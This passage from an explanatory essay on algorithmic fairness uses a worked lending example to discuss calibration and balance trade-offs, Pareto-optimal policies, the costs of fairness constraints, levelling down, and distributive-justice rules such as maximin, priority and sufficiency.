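| Repayers | 0.770 | 0.618 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.0223 |
| Defaulters | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.0109 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0332 |

Each row's weight is the share of all applicants in that row, multiplied by group A's share of the row and by group B's share. For repayers, the weight is 0.6 × 0.575 × 0.425.

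The total depends on how accurate the score is. Members of group A repay more often, so even a perfect score would be higher for them on average. It would put repayers a full point above defaulters, and the difference in repayment rates would account for the whole difference between the groups' average scores. The lender's score puts repayers only 0.26 points above defaulters on average, so the difference in repayment rates accounts for only about a quarter of the difference in scores. The rest is a gap between people in A and B who would behave the same way.

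The lender could remove this imbalance by giving every applicant a score of 0.6, the overall base rate. Repayers in both groups would then have the same average score, as would defaulters. But an applicant with that score would have a 69% chance of repaying in group A and a 51% chance in group B. The mean squared error would rise to 0.24 and the total unfairness to 0.045, all of it miscalibration. Elzayn and Goldin saw less extreme versions of this when they applied standard fairness methods to COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew as accuracy fell. A method that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness from one kind to another, without reducing the total.

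More accurate scores reduce the total. Suppose the lender finds new information that splits the applicants scored 0.6 in each group into two halves, one with a true repayment chance of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. The mean squared error falls to 0.15 and the total to 0.0281. The gap in average scores narrows from 0.152 to 0.138 among repayers and from 0.115 to 0.083 among defaulters. But the identity does not include selection rates, and the gap between them stays at 30 percentage points, since the lender now approves 65% of group A and 35% of group B.

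The total can also be small when the gaps are large. The identity adds up net amounts, so unfairness to group A at one score can cancel unfairness to group B at another. The weights shrink when one group is small, so if group B made up 2% of applicants, a serious injustice to its members would hardly affect the total. Overall calibration may fail when the population changes. The identity also does not determine which kind of unfairness is worse.

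The result also holds in this simple form only for yes-or-no outcomes. For a quantity such as income, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect prediction that is calibrated and balanced in both groups even though the groups' averages differ.

### Getting close on several measures

Few deployers need exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if deployers accept gaps of up to 5 percentage points. It first considers false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy for two groups whose base rates differ by 20 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, 19% of all possible combinations of the two error rates allow near-equality on all three measures, compared with 75% with a tolerance of 5 points.

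They then replaced accuracy with precision and turned to real data on school tests, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. For each outcome and each way of dividing people into groups, a computer searched for a list of people that kept the groups within 5 points of each other on precision and both error rates, without reducing overall precision. In 29 of 32 cases, it found one for at least one list length. This was usually easy when the groups' base rates differed by less than 10 points. At about 20 points it was sometimes possible, as with long commutes by race in New York, but not for a German test in Ukraine where the base rates were 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones.

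The count makes these results look more reassuring than they are, for two reasons. First, the search used the true outcomes, which a real model would have to predict. It showed that suitable lists exist, but not that anyone could find them in advance, which Bell and colleagues leave as the next problem. Second, a tolerance of 5 points is generous for short lists. In the diabetes data, where the base rates for men and women differed by 45 points, only lists of 5% to 10% of patients worked. At the precision used in the search, a 5% list would include about 6% of the people at risk, so a true positive rate of 3% for one sex and 8% for the other could have passed.

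The lender can also bring the groups within 5 points of each other on all three measures, even though their base rates are 18 points apart. It would keep its 200 loans in group B and cut its loans in group A from 500 to 270, choosing by lot among the applicants who score 0.9. Precision would be 90% and the true positive rate 35% in both groups, and the false positive rate would be 9% in group A and 4% in group B. But 230 strong applicants in group A would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain one. Lending more to group B instead would not work, because its precision would have fallen to about 75% by the time its true positive rate came within 5 points of group A's.

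Another approach is to let the model decide only some cases and pass the rest to a person. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes methods that look for a subset of cases in which both groups have the same base rate, so that the theorem no longer applies. For example, the lender could let the model decide on 200 applicants at 0.9, 300 at 0.6 and 200 at 0.3 from each group. The loan officer would then have to decide on 300 of group A's strongest applicants and 300 of group B's weakest, and the whole disparity between the groups would be among those applicants.

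Groups that are nearly equal on a few measures can also differ in ways that nobody measured. Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, the groups can pass every test on a finite list and still fail another. In practice, the remaining difference may be small. In the COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after only two tests, but an algorithm had chosen those tests as the most informative for that dataset. An auditor who checks precision and error rates can't assume that the remaining difference is small.

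## How much of the goal must be given up to reduce a disparity?

The lender in the example earns 490 units and approves half of group A but only a fifth of group B. It can narrow that gap in several ways, some of which reduce its earnings far more than others.

### Four lending policies

| Policy | Who gets a loan | Profit | Approval rates (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | Everyone at 0.9 | 490 | 50%, 20% | 90%, 90% |
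| Extend in B | Everyone at 0.9, and group B's applicants at 0.6 | 430 | 50%, 50% | 90%, 72% |
| Extend in both | Everyone at 0.6 or more | 370 | 80%, 50% | 79%, 72% |
| Cut A | Everyone in B at 0.9, and 200 of the 500 in A, chosen by lot | 280 | 20%, 20% | 90%, 90% |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are profit and a small gap in approval rates, extending in B dominates cutting A, because both policies close the gap but extending in B earns 150 units more. It also dominates extending in both groups, which earns less and leaves the gap at 30 points. It does not dominate the present policy, which has a larger gap but earns more. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier, and the lender has to trade profit against equality only when choosing among them.

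The frontier also includes policies between these two. The lender can narrow the gap by one point by approving 10 more of group B's applicants at 0.6, which loses 2 units. Refusing 10 of group A's strongest applicants would narrow the gap by the same amount but lose 7 units.

The cost per point is constant here only because the example has three scores. With finer scores, the lender would start by lending to applicants just below its break-even point, a two-thirds chance of repaying. A loan to someone with a 0.65 chance of repaying loses 0.05 units on average, compared with 0.2 at 0.6 and 1.1 at 0.3. Closing the first few points of a gap therefore usually costs much less than closing the last few.

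A policy can also look wasteful just because the chosen objectives leave something out. Extending in both groups gives loans to 990 of the 1,200 people who would repay, while extending only in B reaches 810. If lending to people who would repay were a third objective, no other policy in the table would dominate extending in both groups.

Both policies that close the gap treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. If the lender makes more loans in group B, an applicant with a score of 0.6 gets a loan in group B but is refused in group A. If it makes fewer loans in group A, an applicant with a score of 0.9 is certain to get a loan in group B but has only a 40% chance in group A.

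### What the best policies have in common

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered every possible rule for making yes-or-no decisions from a given set of facts about people. They measured fairness by comparing each group's average benefit. They proved that every rule on the frontier applies a cutoff to people's chances of success within each group, and the cutoffs can differ between groups.

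The proof's main idea is a swap. Suppose the lender approves someone in group B with a 0.5 chance of repaying and refuses another with a 0.7 chance. If a loan is worth the same to both, giving it to the second person instead leaves the group's average benefit unchanged and earns the lender 0.6 units more. A rule that allows such a swap therefore cannot be on the frontier.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, had already proved this for some measures of equality. Wilms and Heitz extend the result to partial reductions in a gap and to other ideas of fairness, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible, but their theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time.

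The position of the frontier depends on the gains and losses from each decision and on how chances of success are distributed within each group, not on how the developer trains the model. An auditor who can estimate those distributions can therefore work out the best available tradeoff and see how far a real system falls short of it, without building a rival system.

### Counting benefits instead of approvals

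Comparing approval rates treats every loan as equally beneficial. Suppose instead that a repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1 and a default harms them by 1. The average benefit of a loan is then 0.8 for applicants with a 0.9 probability of repaying, 0.2 for those at 0.6, and −0.4 for those at 0.3. Under the present policy, the average benefit is 0.40 in group A and 0.16 in group B.

Lending to more applicants in group B raises the group's average to 0.22. No lending policy can raise it further, since the remaining applicants would be worse off if they borrowed. The lender keeps 88% of its profit, but group A's average is still 0.18 higher, even though approval rates are now equal. To remove that difference, the lender would have to refuse 225 of group A's strongest applicants, which would cut its profit to 56% of the present level and benefit nobody in group B.

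In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in a 1994 German credit dataset. They measured the lender's utility as expected interest minus losses from default, and allowed a different rule for each group. A maximin rule, which makes the worse-off group as well off as possible, could keep about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Equalizing the groups' average benefits kept less than 75%. The researchers chose the sizes of the benefits and harms themselves, so the contrast is more informative than the exact percentages.

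They also tested the common practice of plotting accuracy against a fairness measure. They found the policies with the best trade-offs between the two, then calculated what each policy was worth to the lender and the applicants. These policies covered only a small part of the possible outcomes, and often a poor part.

This can happen with the lending policies. Extending in B raises the share of correct decisions from 68% to 71% but lowers profit. It is better than the present policy on both accuracy and the approval gap, so a developer who looked only at those two measures would discard the present policy, which is the lender's most profitable option.

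Counting benefits can also have perverse results. In an invented population that Wilms and Heitz analysed, much of the frontier consisted of rules that, in one group, selected the people with the lowest chances of success and refused those with the highest.

The lender would face the same problem if a default cost it only half a unit. It would approve everyone at 0.6 or more, giving average benefits of 0.46 in group A and 0.22 in group B. Group B's average is already as high as it can go, so only a fall in group A's can close the gap. The cheapest first step is to lend to group A's 200 weakest applicants, which harms them and costs the lender just 10 units. The next cheapest is to refuse 200 of group A's 500 strongest applicants while still lending to the weakest, which makes the two groups' average benefits equal.

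This reversal cannot happen when the measure is the selection rate. Wilms and Heitz show that it can happen when selection helps some people and harms others, as in their example of a treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy. In such cases, a deployer should check whom the system selects before accepting a point on the frontier.

### When a gap narrows only if both groups lose

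A deployer might even consider making decisions worse for both groups to narrow the gap between them. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when this could make sense. They define a group's error as the average loss from decisions about its members. They count one outcome as better than another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the errors is no wider, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller.

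How much of the goal must be given up depends on the facts that the algorithm uses as inputs. Suppose the developer finds the best algorithm for group A and the best one for group B. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both.

With balanced inputs, each group has the lower error under the algorithm fitted to it. Frequent job changes, for example, might be a warning sign in one group and mean nothing in the other, so a model fitted to either group misjudges the other. If the developer moves gradually from one algorithm to the other, the two groups' errors must be equal at some point. Equalizing the errors then requires accepting a higher error for one group in exchange for a lower error for the other, and the developer never has a reason to raise both.

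With skewed inputs, such as the lender's, one group has lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other. If error means the share of wrong decisions, the best rule for both groups is to approve everyone at 0.6 or more. This rule makes the wrong decision for about 23% of group A and 29% of group B. If the lender must use one rule for everyone, it can equalise these figures only by refusing some people at 0.9, where group A has more applicants. Refusing a quarter of them at random would raise the error to 33% in both groups.

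Such a choice is consistent for someone who cares enough about the gap, though Liang and colleagues do not recommend it. They cite an experiment on dividing money in which 31% of participants would accept a more equal division that left people worse off. If the lender may use group membership, it can refuse 75 of group A's strongest applicants, which would raise group A's error to 29% and leave group B's unchanged. This is still levelling down, since it harms group A without benefiting anyone.

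Liang and colleagues looked for skew in two health datasets, the first of which was the released hospital data on 48,784 patients that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. The task was to predict which patients would have more than six chronic illnesses the following year. The algorithm that was most accurate for Black patients was wrong about 4.2% of them and 1.9% of white patients. The one that was most accurate for white patients was wrong about 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of white patients. Both made fewer errors about white patients, so the inputs are skewed towards them, and equal error rates would require deliberate mistakes about white patients. Much of the difference comes from how rare severe illness is among white patients. A rule that predicted it for nobody would be wrong about only 2% of them, compared with 6% of Black patients.

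The second dataset covered 101,766 hospital records of people with diabetes and was used to predict who would be readmitted. The error was about 39% for both women and men, whichever group the algorithm favoured, so there was almost no conflict between accuracy and equality. The predictions were also poor, since guessing that nobody would be readmitted would have been wrong 46% of the time.

The same theory applies to proposals to ban certain inputs. Suppose a regulator controls the inputs and a company then chooses the most accurate algorithm. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an input predicts perfectly for one group and is right 60% of the time for the other. The error rates are 0% and 40% with the input and 50% for both groups without it, so a regulator who cares only about the gap would ban it. But if the regulator could add noise to the first group's data alone, both groups would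 have a 40% error rate, which is better for everyone than the ban.

*Algorithm Design* (2026), the published version, concludes that when inputs are not group-skewed, banning group identity or any other informative input is worse than some other way of controlling the inputs, whatever weight the regulator gives to fairness. The working version applies similar reasoning to university admissions. A university that may consider group identity always has a better option than ignoring test scores, but ignoring them can be the best choice for a university that may not consider group identity and cares strongly about equality. The better option may involve deliberately blurring information about one group, which a regulator may have no authority to do.

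### What researchers have measured

Early studies reached opposing conclusions about how much of a system's goal must be given up for fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data from Broward County to study which defendants a court should detain before trial. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants and trained a model, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then searched for the cutoffs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, first with no fairness rule and then under each of three fairness rules.

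| Fairness rule | Detainees who would otherwise go free | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

With no fairness rule, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The estimated losses from adding a fairness rule depend on keeping the number of detainees fixed, so the court must release a higher-risk person for each lower-risk person it detains. The estimates also use arrests to measure crime and leave out any longer-term effects of detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a court could avoid part of the dilemma by offering released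 defendants support or supervision.

Four years later, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reported a much smaller loss of accuracy in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. After training each model, they adjusted the cutoffs for each group to bring the true positive rates closer together. This greatly reduced the disparities and barely changed the precision of the selections.

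The two studies used different measures of fairness and different kinds of decision, so neither refutes the other. More recent work, including Gupta and colleagues' study of the German credit data, has found both large and small losses to the system's goal within a single dataset. There is no typical loss that a deployer could look up.

### Equally good models

All these estimates start from a particular model, and another model might have done just as well with a smaller disparity. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, even though they start from different random settings or rely on different combinations of overlapping facts. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Models with similar overall accuracy can still make different predictions about individuals.

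Suppose the lender trains a second model that gives a score of 0.9 to 450 applicants in group A and 250 in group B, instead of the first model's 500 and 200. If 90% of these people repay, the lender still makes 700 loans, earns 490 units and gets 68% of decisions right. The approval gap falls from 30 points to 20 at no cost to the lender, although some people in group A would be refused loans that they would have received under the first model. If the second model also gives a score of 0.6 to 200 people in group B, approving them too would equalise the approval rates at 45% and cost the lender 40 units, compared with 60 under the first model.

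Wilms and Heitz proved a theorem that limits when a developer can reduce a disparity without losing profit. If the original model already made the best possible estimates from the available facts, any other rule based on those facts would earn less. Equally profitable alternatives exist because real models don't make the best possible estimates, or because a developer can find new facts.

Wilms and Heitz tested a training method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente on US census data, using it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A simple statistical model with a separate cutoff for each group gave a better tradeoff. The simple model did better even when both systems aimed only for accuracy, because Liu and Vicente's method blurred its cutoff, so part of the advantage did not come from treating the groups differently.

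Discrimination law can require developers to search for a better model, but an apparent improvement may be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 people per group, chance alone typically shifts the lender's measured approval gap by about 2 percentage points. If a developer trains a hundred models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, its gap among new applicants will probably be larger. The developer can find this out before using the model by testing it on data that played no part in the choice.

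### What makes the cost small or large

Scarcity can raise or lower the cost of equal approval rates. With unlimited money, they cost the lender 60 units. If it can make only 700 loans, each extra loan to a group B applicant at 0.6 replaces one to a group A applicant at 0.9, and the cost rises to 135 units. But if it can make only 400 loans, equal rates cost nothing, because each group has 200 applicants at 0.9. Cutting A, the least profitable policy in the table, is then as profitable as any other. This may partly explain why Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found such small trade-offs, since a programme that can help only a few of the people who need it can often swap one strong candidate for another.

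Better predictions raise the lender's profit, but they can also raise the cost of equalising the rates. In the earlier case where new information splits the applicants at 0.6 into strong and weak ones, the lender's profit rises to 700 units, but group B no longer has borderline applicants whom the lender could approve at little cost. The cheapest way to equalise the rates is now to refuse 300 strong applicants in group A. This costs 210 units and leaves the lender with 490, as much as it earns today.

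Poor data can make it look as though reducing a disparity requires giving up more or less of the goal than it really does. For example, when the lender's records wrongly counted late payers as defaulters, lending to more people in B looked like a loss although it would have earned money. If a sample is small or unrepresentative, the results may also not hold for other people. In data on hospital patients with sepsis, Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the area between the worst and best combinations of utility and equality a set of rules could cover. Rules that ignored group membership covered 97% of it in the data used to choose them, but only 16% in data on other patients.

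Achieving equality usually means giving up more of the goal when base rates differ greatly, but it can mean giving up some of it even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. A single cutoff detained more people from that group, so equal detention rates would again have required different cutoffs and some loss of safety.

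The cost also depends heavily on whether the deployer may use group membership. If the lender may not, it can only decide what share of all applicants to approve at each score. Its decisions at a score of 0.6 do not affect the gap, because each group has 300 applicants there. The cheapest remaining way to narrow the gap is to randomly refuse some applicants who score 0.9, which costs about 16 units per point instead of 2. Lending to nobody is the only way the lender could close the gap completely without losing money.

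Gupta and colleagues found the same difference in real lending data. When the aim was equal benefits, rules that ignored group membership ("group-blind" rules) covered 18% of the area between the worst and best outcomes in the German data, while rules with a cutoff for each group covered 82%. In data from the lender Home Credit, the figures were 2% and 97%. Replacing the sharp cutoff with a lottery for borderline applicants raised the coverage of group-blind rules to 35% in the German data and 31% in the Home Credit data, although the German gain nearly disappeared on new applicants. When the aim was to help the worse-off group as much as possible, group-blind rules did almost as well as the others in the Home Credit data.

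Removing the group label may not prevent a system from using different cutoffs for different groups. Liu and Vicente's method had no access to the label in the census data. Wilms and Heitz examined its decisions at a point where it had reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 percentage points, and found that it used other facts to apply a lower cutoff to one group and a higher one to the other.

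## How should one group's loss be weighed against another's gain?

To decide whether equal approval rates are worth 60 units of profit, the lender has to know how the change would affect applicants and how to compare some people's gains with others' losses. That comparison is a question of distributive justice, the part of moral philosophy about who should get which benefits and burdens.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, starts from an example by Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Anyone who cares only about the size of the benefits will choose the suburb. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the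 disabled child, although he allows that other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

### Putting a value on each decision

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) shows that measures of fairness between groups rest on four moral choices: how much each decision helps or harms people, which groups to compare, who within those groups has a claim to the benefit, and what makes a distribution just.

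The first choice fills in a small table. For the lender, these are the values behind the average benefits calculated earlier.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Loan approved | +1 | −1 |
| Loan refused | 0 | 0 |

Other values in the table produce the standard measures. If an approved loan is worth 1 whether or not the borrower repays, the group's average is its selection rate. If, in addition, only people who would repay have a claim, the average over those people is the true positive rate. As Baumann and colleagues point out, a bank that equalises true positive rates for men and women therefore assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay it, and that the bank need not consider what happens to people who default.

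### Five rules

The last of the four choices is a rule for comparing distributions. In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are the average benefits of groups A and B. The utilitarian sum can add these averages directly because the groups are the same size. For groups of different sizes, it would first multiply each average by the number of people in the group.

| Rule | Formula | Best of the four lending policies |
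|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Make *a* + *b* as large as possible | Extend in both |
| Equality | Make the gap between *a* and *b* as small as possible | Cut A |
| Maximin | Make the smaller of *a* and *b* as large as possible | Extend in B and extend in both (tied) |
| Priority | Make *k* × the smaller + the larger as large as possible, with *k* above 1 | Extend in both |
| Sufficiency | Bring both *a* and *b* up to at least a minimum, *t* | Depends on *t* |

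The policies score as follows.

| Policy | Average benefit (A, B) | Sum | Gap | Smaller average | Priority score if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 0.40, 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Extend in B | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Extend in both | 0.46, 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Cut A | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

These scores leave out the lender's profit. If a unit of profit counts the same as a unit of benefit to an applicant, the first three policies all total 1,050 units and cutting A totals 600. The first three tie because a loan to someone with a score of 0.6 brings the borrower 0.2 units on average and costs the lender 0.2. Extending in both groups ranks first if applicants' benefits count for slightly more than profit, and the present policy ranks first if they count for slightly less. Extending only in B never ranks first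 alone if both groups' benefits carry the same weight. A lender that prefers it must care about the gap itself or give extra weight to group B's benefits.

So far the two groups have hardly competed, since a lender with enough money can add loans in B without taking any from A. The rules diverge more sharply if the lender can make only 700 loans, because each new loan at 0.6 in group B then replaces one at 0.9 in group A. On average, the person in A loses 0.8 and the person in B gains 0.2.

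On the utilitarian view, the lender should move no loans, because every move lowers the total benefit. This view is attractive because it counts everyone's good equally. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the arrangement with the highest average benefit, which is also the highest total if the number of people is fixed. Critics usually object that the total doesn't reflect who receives the benefits. A lender who maximized it would take a loan from someone who has very little whenever someone better off would gain slightly more from it.

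John Rawls thought that people who did not know their future place in society would protect themselves against the worst one. He concluded that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Maximin would move 240 of the 700 loans to group B, which would bring both groups to an average of 0.208. Group A would lose 192 units in total, and group B would gain 48. Many people find that excessive, and maximin would still recommend the move if group B gained only one unit. In its simple form, maximin also ranks cutting A as equal to the present policy, because group B does equally badly under both. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing how the next worst-off group does. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to one bank's applicants extends it well beyond its intended use.

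On Parfit's less extreme view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh it. He compares being badly off to being at a high altitude. People high up a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, he holds that helping the badly off is urgent because of how badly off they are, whether or not anyone else is doing better. Someone must choose *k* before the formula can be applied. With 700 loans, the lender should move none if *k* is below 4 and 240 if it is above 4. Parfit accepts that his view does not supply this number and that people must use their judgement.

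Egalitarians think that inequality is itself bad or unjust, at least when nobody has chosen or deserved it. Inequality also has bad effects that people with other views can recognise, such as putting some people in the power of others or damaging their self-respect. With 700 loans, the lender would achieve equality by making the same 240 moves as under maximin, but it would achieve equality just as well by closing.

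Harry Frankfurt rejected the idea that equality matters for its own sake. In a 1987 essay, he imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. If everyone got an equal share, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight. According to a review of his book *On Inequality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, what matters to Frankfurt is that people have enough to lead lives they could reasonably find satisfying.

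The difficulty is deciding how much is enough. If the minimum average benefit is 0.2, extending in B and extending in both groups pass. At 0.15 every policy passes, including cutting A, and at 0.25 none does, because no lending policy raises group B above 0.22. The rule also doesn't determine what to do once everyone has reached the minimum, or whom to help first if some people must stay below it. An average of 0.2 also doesn't show whether any particular applicant has enough, which depends on the rest of their life.

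### Why the ranking changes with the use

All these scores depend on the values in the first table, and those values depend on what the system is used for. A borrower who defaults on a small unsecured loan may damage their credit record, while one who defaults on a loan secured on their house can lose the house.

If a default harms the borrower by 2 units instead of 1, a loan to someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying harms them by 0.2 on average. Group B's average benefit is then 0.14 under the present policy and falls to 0.08 if the lender extends lending in B. The approval rates become equal, but the gap in average benefit grows from 0.21 to 0.27. The change hurts the group it was meant to help and loses the lender money. The present policy now ranks best under the sum, priority and maximin, although under maximin it still ties with cutting A. The added loans harm borrowers on average once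 a default harms them more than 1.5 times as much as a repaid loan helps them. The lender can't find the actual ratio of harm to benefit in its own accounts, and it may differ between a car loan and a mortgage made with the same scores.

Baumann and colleagues give a medical example of the same reversal. A hospital is choosing which cancer patients should get a new drug that cures the disease but gives some people serious side effects. Over the following year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. The drug therefore helps, on average, only patients who are more likely than not to avoid side effects, and the hospital already treats all of these. Patients from a minority group are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them.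 To equalise the treatment rates, it would have to treat minority patients who can expect to be worse off with the drug, refuse majority patients who can expect to benefit, or both.

The ranking also depends on who has a claim. If only people who would repay have one, the relevant figures are the true positive rates.

| Policy | True positive rate (A, B) | Gap | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 65%, 35% | 30 points | 35% |
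| Extend in B | 65%, 71% | 5 points | 65% |
| Extend in both | 91%, 71% | 21 points | 71% |
| Cut A | 26%, 35% | 9 points | 26% |

Extending in B now has the smallest gap of the four policies, and extending in both groups is the single best policy under maximin. Cutting A comes last under maximin because it makes group A the worse-off group. Nothing about the applicants or their loans has changed. These figures leave out the borrowers who default, which is hard to defend if a default can ruin someone.

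A deployer should also keep the size of a benefit separate from its moral weight. Gupta and colleagues observe that refusing a qualified applicant may do more harm to someone from a group with fewer resources, because they have fewer alternatives. That is a reason to enter a larger number for that group in the table. Parfit's extra weight for the worse off then applies to benefits of the same size. An analyst who raises the value of a loan to group B because its members are poorer, and then sets *k* at 2 for the same reason, may be counting their poverty twice.

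### Levelling down

Cutting A is a case of levelling down, since it closes the gap without benefiting anyone. If inequality is bad in itself, however, cutting A must be better than the present policy in at least one respect. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. In his starkest example, everyone who can see has their eyes removed, and the eyes are not given to the blind. An egalitarian who thinks natural inequalities are bad must accept that this would be an improvement in one way, which Parfit suggests many people will find impossible to believe.

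Some egalitarians accept that making some people worse off, with no benefit to anyone else, can be an improvement in one respect. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is. He would still not blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." On this pluralist view, the loss to group A can outweigh the gain in equality, and the lender should not make group A worse off. Parfit (2012) replied that this does not meet the objection, because a moral theory can reach the right verdict overall and still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome.

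Egalitarians can also avoid the problem by objecting to unequal treatment as an injustice, without holding that an unequal state of affairs is bad in itself. They can then say that group B's members have a claim to be raised to group A's level but no claim to have group A brought down, and that there is nothing good about lowering group A's level. However, this reply gives less reason to correct inequalities that nobody caused.

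Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness methods often level down without anyone deciding that they should. A rule that two groups must have equal rates does not specify how high those rates should be, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to the cases the model is least sure about, and both groups have such cases. The method therefore raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until the two are equal.

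Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk. This produces more false alarms but catches more cancers, which is a reasonable exchange because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. At some point, though, more false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains then, the developer can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which makes the system miss more of their cancers without helping Black patients.

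To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code, with minor changes, from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gaps between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's rates. A developer could easily overlook this, because fairness reports often give only the difference between two groups' rates, not the rates themselves. These runs alone do not prove that the losses were avoidable. But in a further test on census income data, the researchers equalised the rates at which a model selected men and women by raising the women's rate and leaving the men's unchanged. This reduced the model's overall accuracy.

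The equal-error-rates policy described earlier has the same fault. A lender with enough money can make the 300 new loans in group B and still lend to the 28 strong applicants in group A. It refuses those 28 only to make the error rates match. If the lender can make only a fixed number of loans, however, a loan refused to someone in group A can go to someone else. The refusal is then redistribution, and the levelling-down objection does not apply.

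Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a floor, such as a minimum selection rate or true positive rate for every group. A developer may then worsen one group's results only if this is necessary to improve another's. With a floor of 50% on approval rates, the lender would approve more applicants in group B. This sufficiency rule removes the incentive to cut approvals in group A. But a floor on approvals helps people only if approval is good for them. If a default leaves the borrower 2 units worse off, the same floor makes group B worse off, so the deployer still has to work out what each decision is worth to people before choosing which rate needs a floor.

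Levelling down may sometimes be defensible as a temporary form of pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian people saw this as support. By contrast, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, which treated everyone alike but expressed contempt for Black residents. Like Benton County, a developer could hold back a system that works well only for one group until it works for the other, but software that adjusts error rates automatically does so without any such plan.

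### Are groups the right units?

When the lender lends to 300 more people in group B, 180 repay and gain one unit each, while 120 default and lose one unit each. The group's average rises, but it doesn't show that the 120 who default would have been better off if the lender had refused them.

One response is to apply the rules to individuals, but maximin then absurdly favours lending to nobody. Under all four policies, the worst-off individual is a borrower who defaults, at −1, and any lending risks producing one. The alternative is to judge each loan by the applicant's prospects when they sign. All 300 had a 60% chance of gaining, so each could reasonably have wanted the loan. Philosophers disagree about whether good prospects beforehand are enough to justify the policy to the people it later harms. That justification is weaker if the lender knew the odds and the borrowers did not.

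People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose group B has 500 men and 500 women, and men have 150 of the 200 scores of 0.9 and 250 of the 300 scores of 0.6. Extending in B raises the men's average benefit from 0.24 to 0.34 but the women's only from 0.08 to 0.10. This narrows the gap between groups A and B but widens the gap between men and women in B. Comparing smaller groups would reveal this. Baumann and colleagues warn that moral judgement becomes harder as the number of groups grows, and they would compare only groups where membership plausibly helps cause the inequality.

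Parfit defends giving priority to badly off people, which also differs from giving priority to a group. Some applicants in group B will be rich and some in group A poor, and in those cases giving extra weight to group B favours the wrong person. Even for individuals, Parfit asks whether the worse-off person is the one who has less now or the one who has less over a whole life. For example, a medical student may be poor when she applies for a loan but wealthy for the next forty years.

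### Many small claims against one large one

Suppose a city's fraud detector wrongly stops one family's benefits and they lose their home. The same system saves each of a million taxpayers one euro. If a euro is worth anything to each of them, a utilitarian has to accept that the savings would justify the family's loss if there were enough taxpayers.

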